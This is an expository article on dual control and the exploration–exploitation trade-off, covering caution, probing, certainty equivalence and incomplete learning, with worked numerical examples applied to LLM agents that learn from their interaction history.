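# Caution and probing in agents that learn from their own interaction history

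## What must an agent decide when it learns only from its own history?

An agent that learns from its own interaction history chooses each action using a record of its past actions and what followed them. Large language models that work as agents often learn this way while doing a task. Training has already fixed their weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, so anything new has to reach them as text. Each action earns or loses something now and also affects what the agent will know later. Control engineers have studied this problem since 1960 under the name dual control. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, call it the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

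A user might ask a coding agent to convert a large set of records with a script somebody else wrote, in a repository the agent has never seen. The full job takes most of a night. The agent can start it at once, spend a minute trying the script on ten records, or ask the maintainer whether the script still works. Starting at once may finish the work by morning and will certainly show whether the script works, but a failure would leave a mess to clean up. The ten-record trial teaches the agent nearly as much as a failed full run would, though it produces nothing the user wants. Asking takes the maintainer's time, but it may reveal things that no test would, such as a plan to delete half the records next week.

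Suppose a successful conversion is worth 10, a failed one −20, and leaving the job alone 0. Running the trial is worth −1 and asking is worth −3, and either would show whether the script works. These numbers are the *reward*, the score of how well things go. The agent's *history* is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards that it can condition on, either in its context (the text the model receives as input) or in stored notes. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over what the environment might be like, given that history. In this example, the belief is a 60% chance that the script works. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every possible history.

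*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. An agent with that knowledge would run a working script and leave a broken one alone, for an average reward of 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent that has to learn usually incurs some regret. For linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise, *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) cites a lower bound showing that regret over T steps in an unknown system grows at least in proportion to the square root of T.

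### Where the agent keeps its experience

*In-context adaptation* is a change in behaviour that comes from a longer history while the model's weights stay fixed. Within one context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once, it needs no extra machinery because the earlier commands and their output are still there to read. When the window fills up or the session ends, the agent needs a store outside the model, such as a file of notes that a later session loads. Notes also leave the weights unchanged, but a person or a program has to choose what goes into them, and a wrong note can mislead every later session. Further training instead updates the weights, which changes the function that maps history to action. What the model learns this way takes up no room in the context, but training takes more computation than appending text, and an update that helps with one task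 can hurt another.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares context and weight updates on identical streams of tasks. The researchers tested the model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: issues in one code repository, file handling in a simulated suite of apps, measurements in a text-based laboratory, and faulty queries on one financial database. Tasks in the same environment share a hidden structure, so experience with one can help with the next. Each task appeared once per stream, and the researchers shuffled the tasks into five different orders. The agent could learn from a task only after the model had made 16 attempts at it and the researchers had scored them, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

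Without adaptation, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying earlier attempts in its context raised the mean success rate to between 43.5% and 49.4%, depending on the policy for choosing them. The best policy kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts when the space ran out. Training the weights with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes attempts more likely if they score above their group's average, reached 37.0% alone. SDPO, which trains the model to match its own predictions made with hindsight, reached 27.1%, slightly worse than no adaptation. Combining GRPO with the best context policy gave 51.6%.

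So for this model, most of the available gain came from history alone. But the result is for one fairly small model, and on the database tasks, the longest of the four streams, GRPO slightly outperformed the best context policy (33.1% against 32.7%). The context held raw transcripts of past attempts, so the experiment does not show how well an agent does with notes it writes for itself.

The transcripts also showed a change in how the agent gathered information. With history in its context, it searched the code less, looked up fewer app interfaces and surveyed the laboratory less often, which is sensible for an agent already familiar with the environment. On the database, however, it increasingly submitted an answer without running any exploratory query, and its wrong submissions rose along with its correct ones. In the last task of one stream, the model without history ran a query in all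 16 attempts, while the model with history ran one in none. All of these attempts failed because the grader required the rows in an order that the task never specified. A check is useful only if its result bears on what the agent does not know. Still, Mirtaheri and colleagues see a general risk that an agent used to skipping familiar exploration may also skip checks that the new task needs. Adding GRPO restored much of the querying.

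### Feldbaum's dual control

Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, posed the problem of how much to look before acting to control engineers, who steer systems such as rockets or chemical plants by feeding their measured outputs back into their inputs. According to Corva's (2026) summary in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, a controller facing an uncertain process must both direct the state towards its objective and disturb the process to learn what it is controlling. The state is whatever is true of the system at a given moment, such as the position of a ship or the contents of a repository. *Dual control* means choosing actions by their effect on both present performance and future knowledge.

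Such a controller has two reasons to act differently than it would if it knew everything. *Caution* is changing an action, usually making it smaller or safer, because the estimate behind it is uncertain. *Probing* is choosing an action partly for the information it will bring. The problem is Feldbaum's, but the two names seem to have become established later. Jacobs and Patchell (1972) used them in *Caution and probing in stochastic control* for the terms that a control law may need when estimation and control interact. Caution and probing often conflict; for example, a hard push on a system of unknown responsiveness reveals a lot about it but is also very risky.

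Probing makes sense only if actions can influence how much the agent learns. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) credits Feldbaum with naming this property the *dual effect*. A control has a dual effect if it can affect the quality of later estimates as well as the state. The formal definition uses the estimation error, which is the gap between the true state and its expected value given the history. If the covariance of that error (its expected size and shape, given the history) does not depend on past actions, the control has no dual effect of second order. The agent's actions can then change the state, but not how precisely the agent knows it.

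Corva gives a small example in which an agent can leave a one-dimensional state near 0 or move it to 2. Before the next measurement, the agent's uncertainty has variance 2 in either case. If the sensor's noise has variance 1 everywhere, the measurement provides ½ ln(1 + 2/1) ≈ 0.55 nats of information whatever the agent does (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the noise variance is instead 1 + x², where x is the state, the sensor gets worse away from zero. Staying near 0 still provides about 0.55 nats, but moving to 2 raises the noise variance to 5 and cuts the information to ½ ln(1 + 2/5) ≈ 0.17 nats. The action then affects how much the agent learns as well as the state, just as walking closer to a sign makes it easier to read.

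The dual effect is absent in the simplest textbook problem, where the dynamics are linear and known, the cost is quadratic and the noise is the same everywhere. The best controller there can use *certainty equivalence*, which means acting as if the current best estimate were exactly right. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, stated a theorem that, for linear dynamics and quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order. Corva recounts how Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof and a counterexample to the "only if" direction, a system in which actions change the error covariance but certainty equivalence is still optimal. The "if" direction still holds, so probing has no benefit where actions cannot change what the agent learns.

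Unlike the agent in that textbook case, the coding agent does not know the rules of its environment. It learns about the script only by running it, reading it or asking about it.

### Passive and active learning

Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, called learning "accidental" when information arrives as a by-product of actions taken for other reasons, and "deliberate" when the controller probes for it. The usual terms are *passive learning*, which uses whatever data arrive, and *active learning*, which plans for future data. Even if a passive learner processes its history perfectly, it does not consider what each action would let it find out before it acts. An active learner can work out in advance what it might observe after each action and what it would then do.

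This gives three decision rules, and in the example of the conversion script they recommend three different things.

- The certainty-equivalent rule takes the likeliest case, a working script, as settled and starts the full job. It expects 10. Its true average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- The cautious rule weighs every possibility in the belief, but it counts only what the action itself will earn. The full job scores −2, the trial −1 and asking −3, so it leaves the job alone and gets 0.
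- The dual rule also counts what an action makes possible later. A trial followed by the full job if the trial succeeds is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Asking first is worth 3, or more if the answer also helps with later jobs.

A fully informed agent would average 6, so the regrets are 8, 6 and 1. The certainty-equivalent agent at least finds out overnight whether the script works. The cautious agent will face the same 60% tomorrow, because its rule minimises the expected loss over a single step. *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) therefore also calls this rule "one-step control".

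The numbers above favour probing, but it was easy to choose numbers that would. Bar-Shalom and Tse ran a fairer comparison in 1976. Their simulated controller had two moves to keep a quantity near zero against a constant push, and it did not know how strongly, or in which direction, its input acted. In one of seven settings, its best estimate of that strength was zero. The certainty-equivalent rule treated this estimate as true and applied no input, but the controller learns nothing about its inputs by applying zero. The cautious rule also chose zero, as did two rules designed to take learning into account. All four had an average cost of 24.10. An approximate dual rule chose a first input of 2.40 and had an average cost of 18.70, close to the 17.60 of the best first move the researchers found by search.

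In the other six settings the estimate was not zero, and the controller learned something from ordinary control moves. The cautious rule beat the approximate dual rule in all six, though mostly by small margins. With only two moves, a controller has little time to benefit from what it learns, and Bar-Shalom and Tse wanted longer trials before drawing conclusions. Still, active learning helps when passive learning would leave the agent stuck, and it can be wasteful when the agent would get the information anyway.

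How an agent should explore also depends on whether it can start over. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fairly simple exploration can do well when the same problem restarts repeatedly with unchanged dynamics. In a single ongoing trial, nobody resets the controller to a known state, so it has to explore carefully to avoid disaster. A coding agent working in someone's live repository is often in this position.

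The dual rule has one large drawback, which is that it can be computed exactly for only a few simple systems. According to Wittenmark's *Adaptive dual control* (2002), many of the practical substitutes start with a cautious controller and add some form of probing.

### How far a language model resembles a controller

Part of the comparison between Tse's controller and a language-model agent is exact. Tse defines a control law as a mapping from an information state to a control, and the full sequence of past observations and controls can serve as the information state. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe a language model in use as a fixed function from its context to probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). If software turns the tokens into commands and puts the output of those commands back into the context, the model and software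 together also map history to actions, provided the context holds the full history. Once old episodes drop out, the agent has less information than Tse's controller would have.

Amayuelas and colleagues distinguish varying one's actions and inputs from improving one's predictions about the environment. They argue that current language agents, as fixed functions, do the first without choosing actions for what they would learn. That may well be true of many agents, but fixed weights do not establish it. An optimal dual controller is also a fixed function from history to action, which its designer could in principle write down before the first move, and it probes whenever probing improves its expected performance. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether computation over the context could partly substitute for updating a model of the environment.

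In other respects, a language model resembles an adaptive controller less closely. An engineer can inspect the controller's parameter estimate and its uncertainty directly. A language model has no such variable, so any belief it holds has to be inferred from its answers, behaviour or internal activations. It also has no explicit measure of how good or bad each outcome is. The user of the coding agent never said, for example, that a failed night is twice as bad as a successful one is good. The possible states of a codebase cannot be neatly listed, and the agent's actions include anything it can type. The model also starts with a great deal of general knowledge, so it may make a good first move without using the history, which is why Mirtaheri and colleagues measured every gain against the same model without adaptation. Calling a language model cautious or certainty-equivalent therefore describes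 how it behaves in a given situation, and does not imply that it computes anything like the corresponding rule.

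## How do caution and probing change a single action?

The coding agent had three separate options: run the full job, try ten records or ask. In most control problems, the action is a number, such as how far to open a valve. Under uncertainty, caution usually makes that number smaller, and probing usually makes it larger. Both effects appear in a system with only one unknown quantity, where the algebra is short.

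Let the output be y = bu + noise, where u is the action, b is the *gain* (the output per unit of action), and the noise has mean zero and variance s. The agent wants y to hit a target w. It does not know b, and its belief about b is a normal distribution with mean m and variance p. A guest using an unfamiliar shower has roughly this problem. The guest turns the tap by u, the temperature changes by y, and w is the change the guest wants. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) uses this model because it has no dynamics of its own, so only what the agent has learned carries over from one attempt to the next.

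### Why caution makes the action smaller

The certainty-equivalent rule treats m as the true gain. The average output would then be mu, so the action that hits the target is u = w/m.

The cautious rule uses the whole belief and minimises the expected squared error. For an action u, that error is

E[(y − w)²] = (mu − w)² + pu² + s.

The first term is the squared error if the estimate is right and there is no noise. The second term arises because the action multiplies any mistake about the gain. If the true gain is 0.3 above the estimate, an action of 1 overshoots by an extra 0.3 and an action of 10 by an extra 3. The noise adds s whatever the agent does. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2m(mu − w) + 2pu = 0, and so

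u = mw/(m² + p).

This is the certainty-equivalent action multiplied by m²/(m² + p), so the reduction depends on how large the uncertainty is relative to the estimate. If the standard deviation of the belief is a tenth of m, caution reduces the action by about 1%. If the two are equal, caution halves it.

Klenske and Hennig add a penalty on effort, equal to U times the square of the action. The certainty-equivalent formula then has U + m² in its denominator, and the cautious formula has U + m² + p. Uncertainty about the gain therefore has the same effect on the action as increasing U by p.

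### Why a larger action teaches more

After acting, the agent sees y. Dividing by u gives y/u = b + noise/u, which is a direct measurement of the gain with noise variance s/u². Doubling the action cuts that variance to a quarter. To combine this measurement with what it already believed, the agent adds the two *precisions*, which are the inverses of the variances. The new precision is 1/p + u²/s, and the variance that remains is

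p/(1 + pu²/s).

An action of zero leaves the variance at p. The noise variance s affects how much any other action reduces it. The cautious action does not depend on s, so an agent that follows the cautious rule will take the same action however noisy the result will be.

The observed output y does not appear in this formula, so the agent can calculate how much it will learn from an action before taking it, though not which way its estimate will move. Wang and colleagues write the new estimate as the old one plus a random step. The variance of that step equals the reduction in the variance of the belief, so the more the agent learns from an action, the further its estimate may move.

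### One formula for both

Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a university lecture, puts the certainty-equivalent, cautious and probing actions in one family:

u = mw/(m² − rp).

Setting r = 0 gives certainty equivalence, r = −1 gives caution, and any r above 0 gives active learning. The formula minimises (mu − w)² − r·pu², so a negative r charges the agent for acting on an uncertain gain and a positive r pays it for doing so. (Ritschel's slide prints the objective with the full expected squared error in place of the first term. That error already contains pu², which would shift r by one and make 0 the cautious choice.)

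Rewarding pu² makes sense because the action raises the precision of the estimate by the proportion pu²/s. According to Wittenmark, any such term added to the cost function should depend on the action that the controller has yet to choose and reflect the quality of the estimates, and pu² does both.

When m = w = p = s = 1, the agent's best guess is that one unit of action produces one unit of output. The standard deviation of this estimate is also one, so there is a 16% chance that the gain is negative, which in the shower would mean that the tap works the wrong way round.

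| Choice | r | Action | Expected squared error before noise | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Active | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |

For the present attempt, the certainty-equivalent action is no better than leaving the tap alone. Its expected result is exactly on target, but the uncertain gain adds as much loss as the accuracy removes. Its advantage over doing nothing is that it halves the variance of the gain. The active action has an expected result of 2 when the target is 1, which adds 1 to the loss, and the uncertain gain adds another 4.

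The formula is valid only while m² exceeds rp. Otherwise, the reward for information grows at least as fast as the penalty for missing, and the objective has no minimum. In this example, r has to stay below 1, and the action becomes sensitive to r well before that limit, already reaching 10 at r = 0.9. The designer can't use the formula to choose r, because the right reward depends on how often the agent will use what it learns.

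To estimate how much probing is worthwhile, suppose the agent makes a second attempt at the same target and uses the cautious rule. Its expected squared error on that attempt, before noise and averaged over the possible results of the first, is about 0.49 if the first action was cautious, 0.42 if it was certainty-equivalent and 0.29 if it was active. Compared with caution, the active action raises the expected squared error by 4.5 on the first attempt and lowers it by about 0.2 on the second. The best first action for two attempts is about 0.52, barely above the cautious 0.5. Even if the error were 0.2 lower on every later attempt, the agent would need 23 of them to make up for a first action of 2. It would probably need more, since a cautious agent also learns from each attempt. So r = 0.5 illustrates the arithmetic of probing, but it would be a poor choice for most agents with this belief.

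Information gained from the last attempt in a series cannot improve a later one. Klenske and Hennig point out that the cautious action is therefore optimal for that attempt, and that probing can help only if at least two actions remain. For longer series, Wang and colleagues note that even this small model generally has no exact formula for the lowest achievable loss, so researchers have computed it numerically or approximated it. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed it numerically for a closely related system, in which each action adds to a running total.

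### Uncertainty that does not call for caution

The cautious rule shrinks the action because the error term pu² grows with u. Some problems have no such term. Suppose the agent must set u equal to an unknown quantity b, and its loss is the squared difference (u − b)². The expected loss is (u − m)² + p. The uncertainty adds p whatever the agent does, so the certainty-equivalent choice u = m is the best single action. Wang and colleagues study losses of this kind, which measure error in the action, but the observation is still y = bu + noise. A larger action is therefore still more informative, and any departure from u = m is due only to the value of information.

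In one of their examples, the future loss is m² + λp, evaluated after the observation, where m is the estimate, p is its remaining variance, and λ is the weight on that variance. With m = p = s = 1, their formula puts the best action at about 1.20 for λ = 2, exactly 1 (the certainty-equivalent action) for λ = 1, and about 0.86 for λ = 0.5. Learning lowers p but also makes the next estimate less predictable, which raises the average of m² by the same amount, so the two effects cancel when λ = 1.

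For λ below 1, information has negative value, and the best action is one that avoids learning. This should not happen to an agent that plans its whole future correctly, since it could always ignore what it saw. It can happen here because Wang and colleagues allow future costs that no control problem produces, including approximations that a designer might use. A bad approximation of the future can therefore make a controller avoid information that would have helped it. Information can also correctly have zero value. In another of their examples, remaining variance adds to the cost only while it is above a threshold, so an agent whose variance is below the threshold has no reason to probe, even though it could still learn more.

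### Splitting the expected cost into three parts

A fixed r pays the same price for information whether the agent has two moves left or two hundred. Bar-Shalom and Tse instead estimate what the information will be worth later. Their method takes a candidate action and predicts where it will lead. It then plans the remaining moves as if the estimates were exact and there were no noise. The cost of this imagined path is the *deterministic* part. Next, the method approximates how much random departures from the path will add, allowing for the corrections that the controller will make as new observations come in. This extra cost has a caution part and a probing part, so that

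expected cost = deterministic + caution + probing.

The caution part covers the uncertainty that the controller faces before it can respond, and the noise in later steps. The present action cannot reduce this uncertainty, but it can change how much the uncertainty worsens performance. With an unknown gain, a large input spreads out the possible next states, which is the effect of the pu² term above.

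The probing part covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions. It weights each remaining variance by how much that variance would harm those decisions, and this weight is approximately the value of information. The weights are never negative, so an action that leaves less uncertainty makes this part smaller. The name is a little misleading, because this part measures the harm from remaining uncertainty, which more probing reduces. The controller searches the candidate actions for the one with the lowest total, and repeats the procedure at its next move.

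*The DUAL Approach in an Infinite Horizon Model* (Amman and Tucci, 2017) works out all three parts for a policy maker who steers one economic quantity towards zero. In its numerical example, the estimated gain is −0.5 with variance 0.25, the noise has variance 1, the size of the action isn't penalized, and each period counts 5% less than the one before. If the quantity starts at 1, the deterministic part alone is lowest at an action of 2, which would bring the quantity exactly to zero if the estimate were right. Adding the caution part lowers the best action to 1. Adding the probing part raises it to about 1.28, still well below 2.

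The deterministic and caution parts in this example are parabolas in the first action, but the probing part is one quadratic divided by another, so the total can have more than one local minimum. In a two-move example by Klenske and Hennig, where the variance of the gain is ten times the square of its mean, the expected cost has a minimum on each side of zero, because a push in either direction reveals the gain. When there are several minima, a numerical search that starts in the wrong place can settle on the wrong action. Amman and Tucci (2023), in *Approximating an Infinite Horizon Model in the Presence of Optimal Experimentation*, found that several minima become more likely as uncertainty about the gain rises, which is when one would most want the method to work.

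### Seven problems with two moves

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested the method on the task already described, in which a controller has two moves to hold a quantity near zero against a constant push. They also penalized effort. They simulated 10,000 runs for each first move they assessed, reusing the same random numbers across first moves. Each run drew a true gain from the controller's belief, applied the first move, updated the estimate and then made the best possible last move, which is a cautious one. Because every run ended this way, the rules differed only in their first move, and a controller that used certainty equivalence for both moves would have done worse than these results suggest.

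In Case I, the push is 3.5 per step and the estimated gain is −0.5 with variance 0.5. The deterministic part of the cost is lowest at a first action of 2.53, the certainty-equivalent choice. As the action grows, the caution part rises steadily and the probing part falls much more slowly. The sum of the three parts is lowest at 1.33, which is the action under the approximate dual rule. Caution therefore dominates here, but the rule reduced the action too much. The best first action in the simulations was 1.63, with an average cost of 17.230, against 18.158 for certainty equivalence. The plain cautious rule gave an action of 1.71 and a cost of 17.239, almost the same as the optimum. The one-step formula predicts this action fairly well. With an effort charge of 1, the variance raises the denominator from 1.25 to 1.75, which would reduce the action to 71% of the certainty-equivalent one, compared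 with 68% in the simulations.

Case II is the same except that the penalty on effort is a fifth as large. Because of the smaller penalty, the certainty-equivalent rule's first action doubled to 5.30, and its loss was 37% above the optimum. The cautious rule's first action was 2.69, and its loss was within 0.3% of the optimum.

Case IV is the setting described earlier, in which the estimated gain m is zero and only the approximate dual rule acted. The cautious formula has m in its numerator, so it gives zero, and with a penalty on effort the certainty-equivalent action is zero too. The adaptive methods by MacRae and Chow also did nothing. Without any action, the push carries the quantity from 0 to 3.5 and then to 5.95, which accounts for nearly all of the loss from doing nothing. In a longer trial, a cautious controller can stay near zero in this way, a failure that engineers call turn-off.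 The approximate dual rule's first action was too large, since the best was only 1.67, but it still achieved most of the possible improvement.

The average costs in all seven cases were as follows.

| Case | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | MacRae | Chow | Approximate dual | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.158 | 17.239 | 17.246 | 17.396 | 17.350 | 17.230 |
| II | 17.178 | 12.533 | 12.530 | 13.100 | 12.652 | 12.497 |
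| III | 18.474 | 14.554 | 14.633 | 14.550 | 15.070 | 14.538 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.888 | 1.921 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
| VI | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.411 | 1.467 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that there was "no superiority between the algorithms considered", including their own. Every rule except certainty equivalence had the lowest cost in at least one case. But outside Cases IV and VII, the best rule beat the second best by only about 0.2% or less, so which rule came first means little. The two large effects in the table are the increase in cost from having no caution, which is greatest in Cases II and III, and the increase from not probing in Case IV.

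Case VII is harder to interpret. There is no penalty for missing the target after the first move, which should make that move a good time to experiment, and the best first action was 0.85, well above the certainty-equivalent 0.34. Bar-Shalom and Tse nevertheless class it with the cases in which caution dominates. They may be right, because the cautious rule also chose a first action (0.49) larger than the certainty-equivalent one, perhaps to spread the effort over two moves. The approximate dual rule chose 0.08 and performed worst. It estimated the value of information using an approximation around one imagined path, which evidently failed here.

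*Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) describes a later attempt to sort control problems by whether caution or probing dominates. The aim was to identify the problems in which a sophisticated algorithm is likely to be much better than a simple one.

### Horizon and accidental learning

Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the cautious rule's success to the short horizon and to accidental learning from ordinary control moves. In Case I, where the noise variance is 0.2, the variance formula shows that the cautious first action of 1.71 reduces the variance of the gain from 0.5 to 0.06, or by 88%. The rule achieves this without placing any value on information, and it leaves very little for deliberate probing to add. In Case IV, the best first action of 1.67 produces almost the same amount of learning, but learning is the only reason to take it, whereas the Case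 I action was chosen for ordinary control.

Klenske and Hennig later ran a modern version of the approximate dual method over longer trials. In one experiment, a controller had 20 steps to steer a cart along a track whose slopes it did not know. It had to hold the cart still for about five steps, then the cart's position did not matter for about five more, and then the cart had to follow a demanding path in both directions. The certainty-equivalent controller learned only by accident, and holding still taught it little, so it had a poor model when the cart had to move. Another controller received a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, much like a positive r, and experimented from the start, when errors were heavily penalized. The dual controller held off experimenting until the cart's position did not matter. Over 50 runs, its average cost was 1.96, compared with 2.49 for the certainty-equivalent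 controller and 2.64 for the one with the bonus. A controller that knew the slopes averaged 1.75.

In another experiment, the cart's path crossed only one of two unknown slopes. The bonus controller could not distinguish the slope that mattered from the other, and it sometimes explored the wrong one. Its average cost was 20.88, against 15.72 for certainty equivalence and 14.33 for the dual controller. Klenske and Hennig built these toy systems to show differences in behaviour, and individual runs varied a lot. Still, in all four of their experiments, the dual controller had the lowest cost and the bonus controller did worse than certainty equivalence, which never probes on purpose.

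## How does a simple adaptive rule stop learning too early?

In the cart experiments, the certainty-equivalent controller learned by accident, but in other problems this accidental learning stops. An agent can settle permanently on a wrong estimate because the actions based on it never produce evidence against it, a failure known as *incomplete learning*. A cautious agent can instead get stuck through *turn-off*, when it becomes so uncertain that it hardly acts and therefore learns very little.

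### Abandoning the better option

Suppose a coding agent can search a repository in two ways. Option A, a plain text search the agent has used many times, is worth 0.5 per task. Option B, a new indexing tool, works 70% of the time and is worth 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. The agent knows the value of A but not how often B works. It tries B once, and from then on it uses whichever option has the higher average.

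With probability 0.3, the first try fails. B's average is then 0, so the agent goes back to A, and no result from A can change its estimate of B. It loses 0.2 per task from then on. Even after a successful first try, later failures can pull B's average below 0.5. Overall, the agent abandons B with probability 3/7 (about 43%) if it stays with B when the averages are equal, or 60% if it returns to A.

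Replacing the average with a Bayesian estimate would not help. An agent that starts out considering every success rate for B equally likely estimates the rate as (successes + 1)/(tries + 2), which is below one half in exactly the same histories as the average. More initial data does help. If the agent had to try B ten times before choosing, it would abandon B only about 11% of the time. But if B were worse than A, most of those tries would be wasted, and the agent can't know beforehand whether B is worse.

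Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out how general this failure is. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, and the greedy algorithm always takes the option that currently looks best. They define a *decoy* as a false model of the rewards that ranks an inferior option first but predicts that option's reward correctly. In the example, "B works 30% of the time" is a decoy because it makes A look like the best choice, and A's average reward really is 0.5.

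If a greedy agent cannot rule out a decoy in advance and starts with one sample of each option, it provably has some chance of choosing the decoy's option in every later round. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time. The chance may be tiny, since the proven lower bound on it shrinks exponentially with the number of options. But decoys are common. In several standard families of problems, including those where the reward is a linear function of an option's features, the greedy algorithm fails in this sense on almost all instances.

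### Right about one policy and wrong about the others

The same thing can happen when actions change the state of the environment. A certainty-equivalent agent then typically computes the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, which is the model that makes the recorded history most probable, and follows the best policy for that model. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory of this procedure to the 1970s. Mandl proved in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. The search example fails this condition because the results of A are equally likely whether B is good or bad.

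Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 what happens without Mandl's condition. Let p\* be the true model, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Let p∞ and π∞ be the estimate and policy on which the agent settles. Then

p∞(s′ | s, π∞(s)) = p\*(s′ | s, π∞(s)) for all s and s′.

The estimate correctly predicts the results of the actions the agent takes, but the equation does not constrain its predictions for other actions. Engineers call this *closed-loop identification*, because a loop is closed when a system's output determines its next input. A commuter who believes the motorway is always jammed may take the back road every morning, predict the journey time perfectly, and never find out that the motorway is clear.

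The agent also never ends up overestimating the best reward it could get. Let J(p, π) be the expected reward of policy π if model p were true. Because the final estimate p∞ is right about the agent's own policy π∞, J(p∞, π∞) = J(p\*, π∞). The left side is the highest reward any policy could earn if p∞ were true, since the agent chose π∞ to be optimal for p∞. The right side can't exceed J(p\*, π\*), the highest reward that is really attainable, and is lower if π∞ is suboptimal. In that case, the agent underestimates the best reward it could get. Mete and colleagues describe this as a bias of the maximum-likelihood estimate towards models with lower optimal reward.

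The bias arises because the agent's estimate determines which data it collects next. If the coding agent overrates B, it uses B and the results correct the mistake, but if it underrates B, it uses A and learns nothing more about B. This happens even with only two tasks. Suppose B works 70% of the time and the agent tries it a second time only if the first try succeeded. Its average for B is then 0 with probability 0.3, 0.5 with probability 0.21 and 1 with probability 0.49, so the expected average is 0.595. Trying B twice regardless of the first result would give an expected average of 0.7.

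The agent's planning adds a second error. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that a certainty-equivalent agent values each action as if it would never revise its policy afterwards.

### Optimism as a correction

One remedy is to tilt the estimate in the other direction. Mete and colleagues credit Kumar and Becker (1982) with one of the first methods of this kind, *reward-biased maximum likelihood*. After t rounds, the agent chooses the model that maximises

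α(t) × (best reward attainable under the model) + (1/t) × (log-likelihood of the history),

and then acts optimally for that model. The weight α(t) must go to zero, so that evidence eventually overrules hope. But tα(t) must grow without limit, so that a fixed amount of bad luck can't keep an option out of use for ever. Kumar and Becker proved that under these conditions the estimate and the policy converge, when averaged over time, to the true model and an optimal policy.

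In the search example, suppose the agent knows that B works either 70% or 30% of the time, and its only try of B has failed. That failure had probability 0.3 under the good model and 0.7 under the bad one, so the bad model leads by 0.85 in log-likelihood. The best attainable reward is 0.7 under the good model and 0.5 under the bad one. If we multiply the objective by t, this difference in reward gives the good model an advantage of 0.2 × tα(t). While the agent uses A, the bad model's lead stays at 0.85 and the good model's advantage grows. With α(t) = 1/√t, the advantage exceeds 0.85 at round 18, and the agent tries B again.

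Optimism loses the most when B really is bad. Each further try adds 0.34 on average to the bad model's lead, and the agent returns to A until the growing advantage catches up with that lead. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent tries B roughly 60 times and loses 0.2 each time. A weaker bias, α(t) = (ln t)/t, cuts that to about 5 tries, but after an unlucky first try the agent doesn't try B again until round 70.

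Mete and colleagues apply the idea to DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a simulator of its environment (a *world model*) and trains its policy inside that simulator. Because the policy learns only from imagined experience, they consider this analogous to certainty equivalence. They add a term to the simulator's training that pushes its predictions towards outcomes with higher reward. On a benchmark of Atari games with little training data, this raised the mean score from 97% to 153% of human performance, though a few large gains can raise such a mean considerably. The improvement was uneven in the hardest exploration games. With much longer training, the optimistic version nearly doubled the original's score in Private Eye but only matched it in Montezuma's Revenge.

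### Adjustments that die out

The coding agent got stuck partly because it had only two options, and a small change in its estimate of B left its choice unchanged. If the action is a number, every new result moves the estimate and therefore the action, so the agent experiments without deliberately probing. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) prove in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that such experimentation usually dies out.

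In their model, an action x produces y = α + βx + noise, and the agent knows neither the baseline α nor the slope β. The guest in the shower knew the baseline (leaving the tap alone changed nothing), so any turn of the tap revealed something about the gain. When the baseline is unknown, repeating one action can't separate α from β, so the agent has to vary x. Each round adds roughly D² to the precision of the slope estimate, where D is the gap between the current action and the average of past actions, so an action equal to that average adds nothing.

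Kaji and colleagues take as one example a firm that chooses an amount x of advertising, observes sales y and pays a cost of x²/2. If the firm knew the slope, the best choice would be x = β, so a firm that maximises its present payoff sets x equal to its current estimate. After many rounds, the gap follows approximately

next D = (1 + noise/V) × current D,

where V is the precision of the slope. The factor in brackets averages 1, but repeated multiplication by such a factor tends to shrink a number. A factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5, for example, leaves 0.75 of the original. A smaller gap produces less information, so the estimate moves less and the next gap is smaller still. Growing precision weakens this effect, but Kaji and colleagues prove that the gaps still shrink fast enough to keep total precision finite.

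The theorem applies to rules that meet two conditions. The action must vary smoothly with the agent's belief, and it must change when the agent's estimates of baseline and slope shift in offsetting ways that its current data cannot detect. For almost every true parameter where these conditions hold, the agent settles on a wrong slope with probability one. Rules that steer the predicted outcome to a fixed target violate the second condition, and agents that use them can learn fully.

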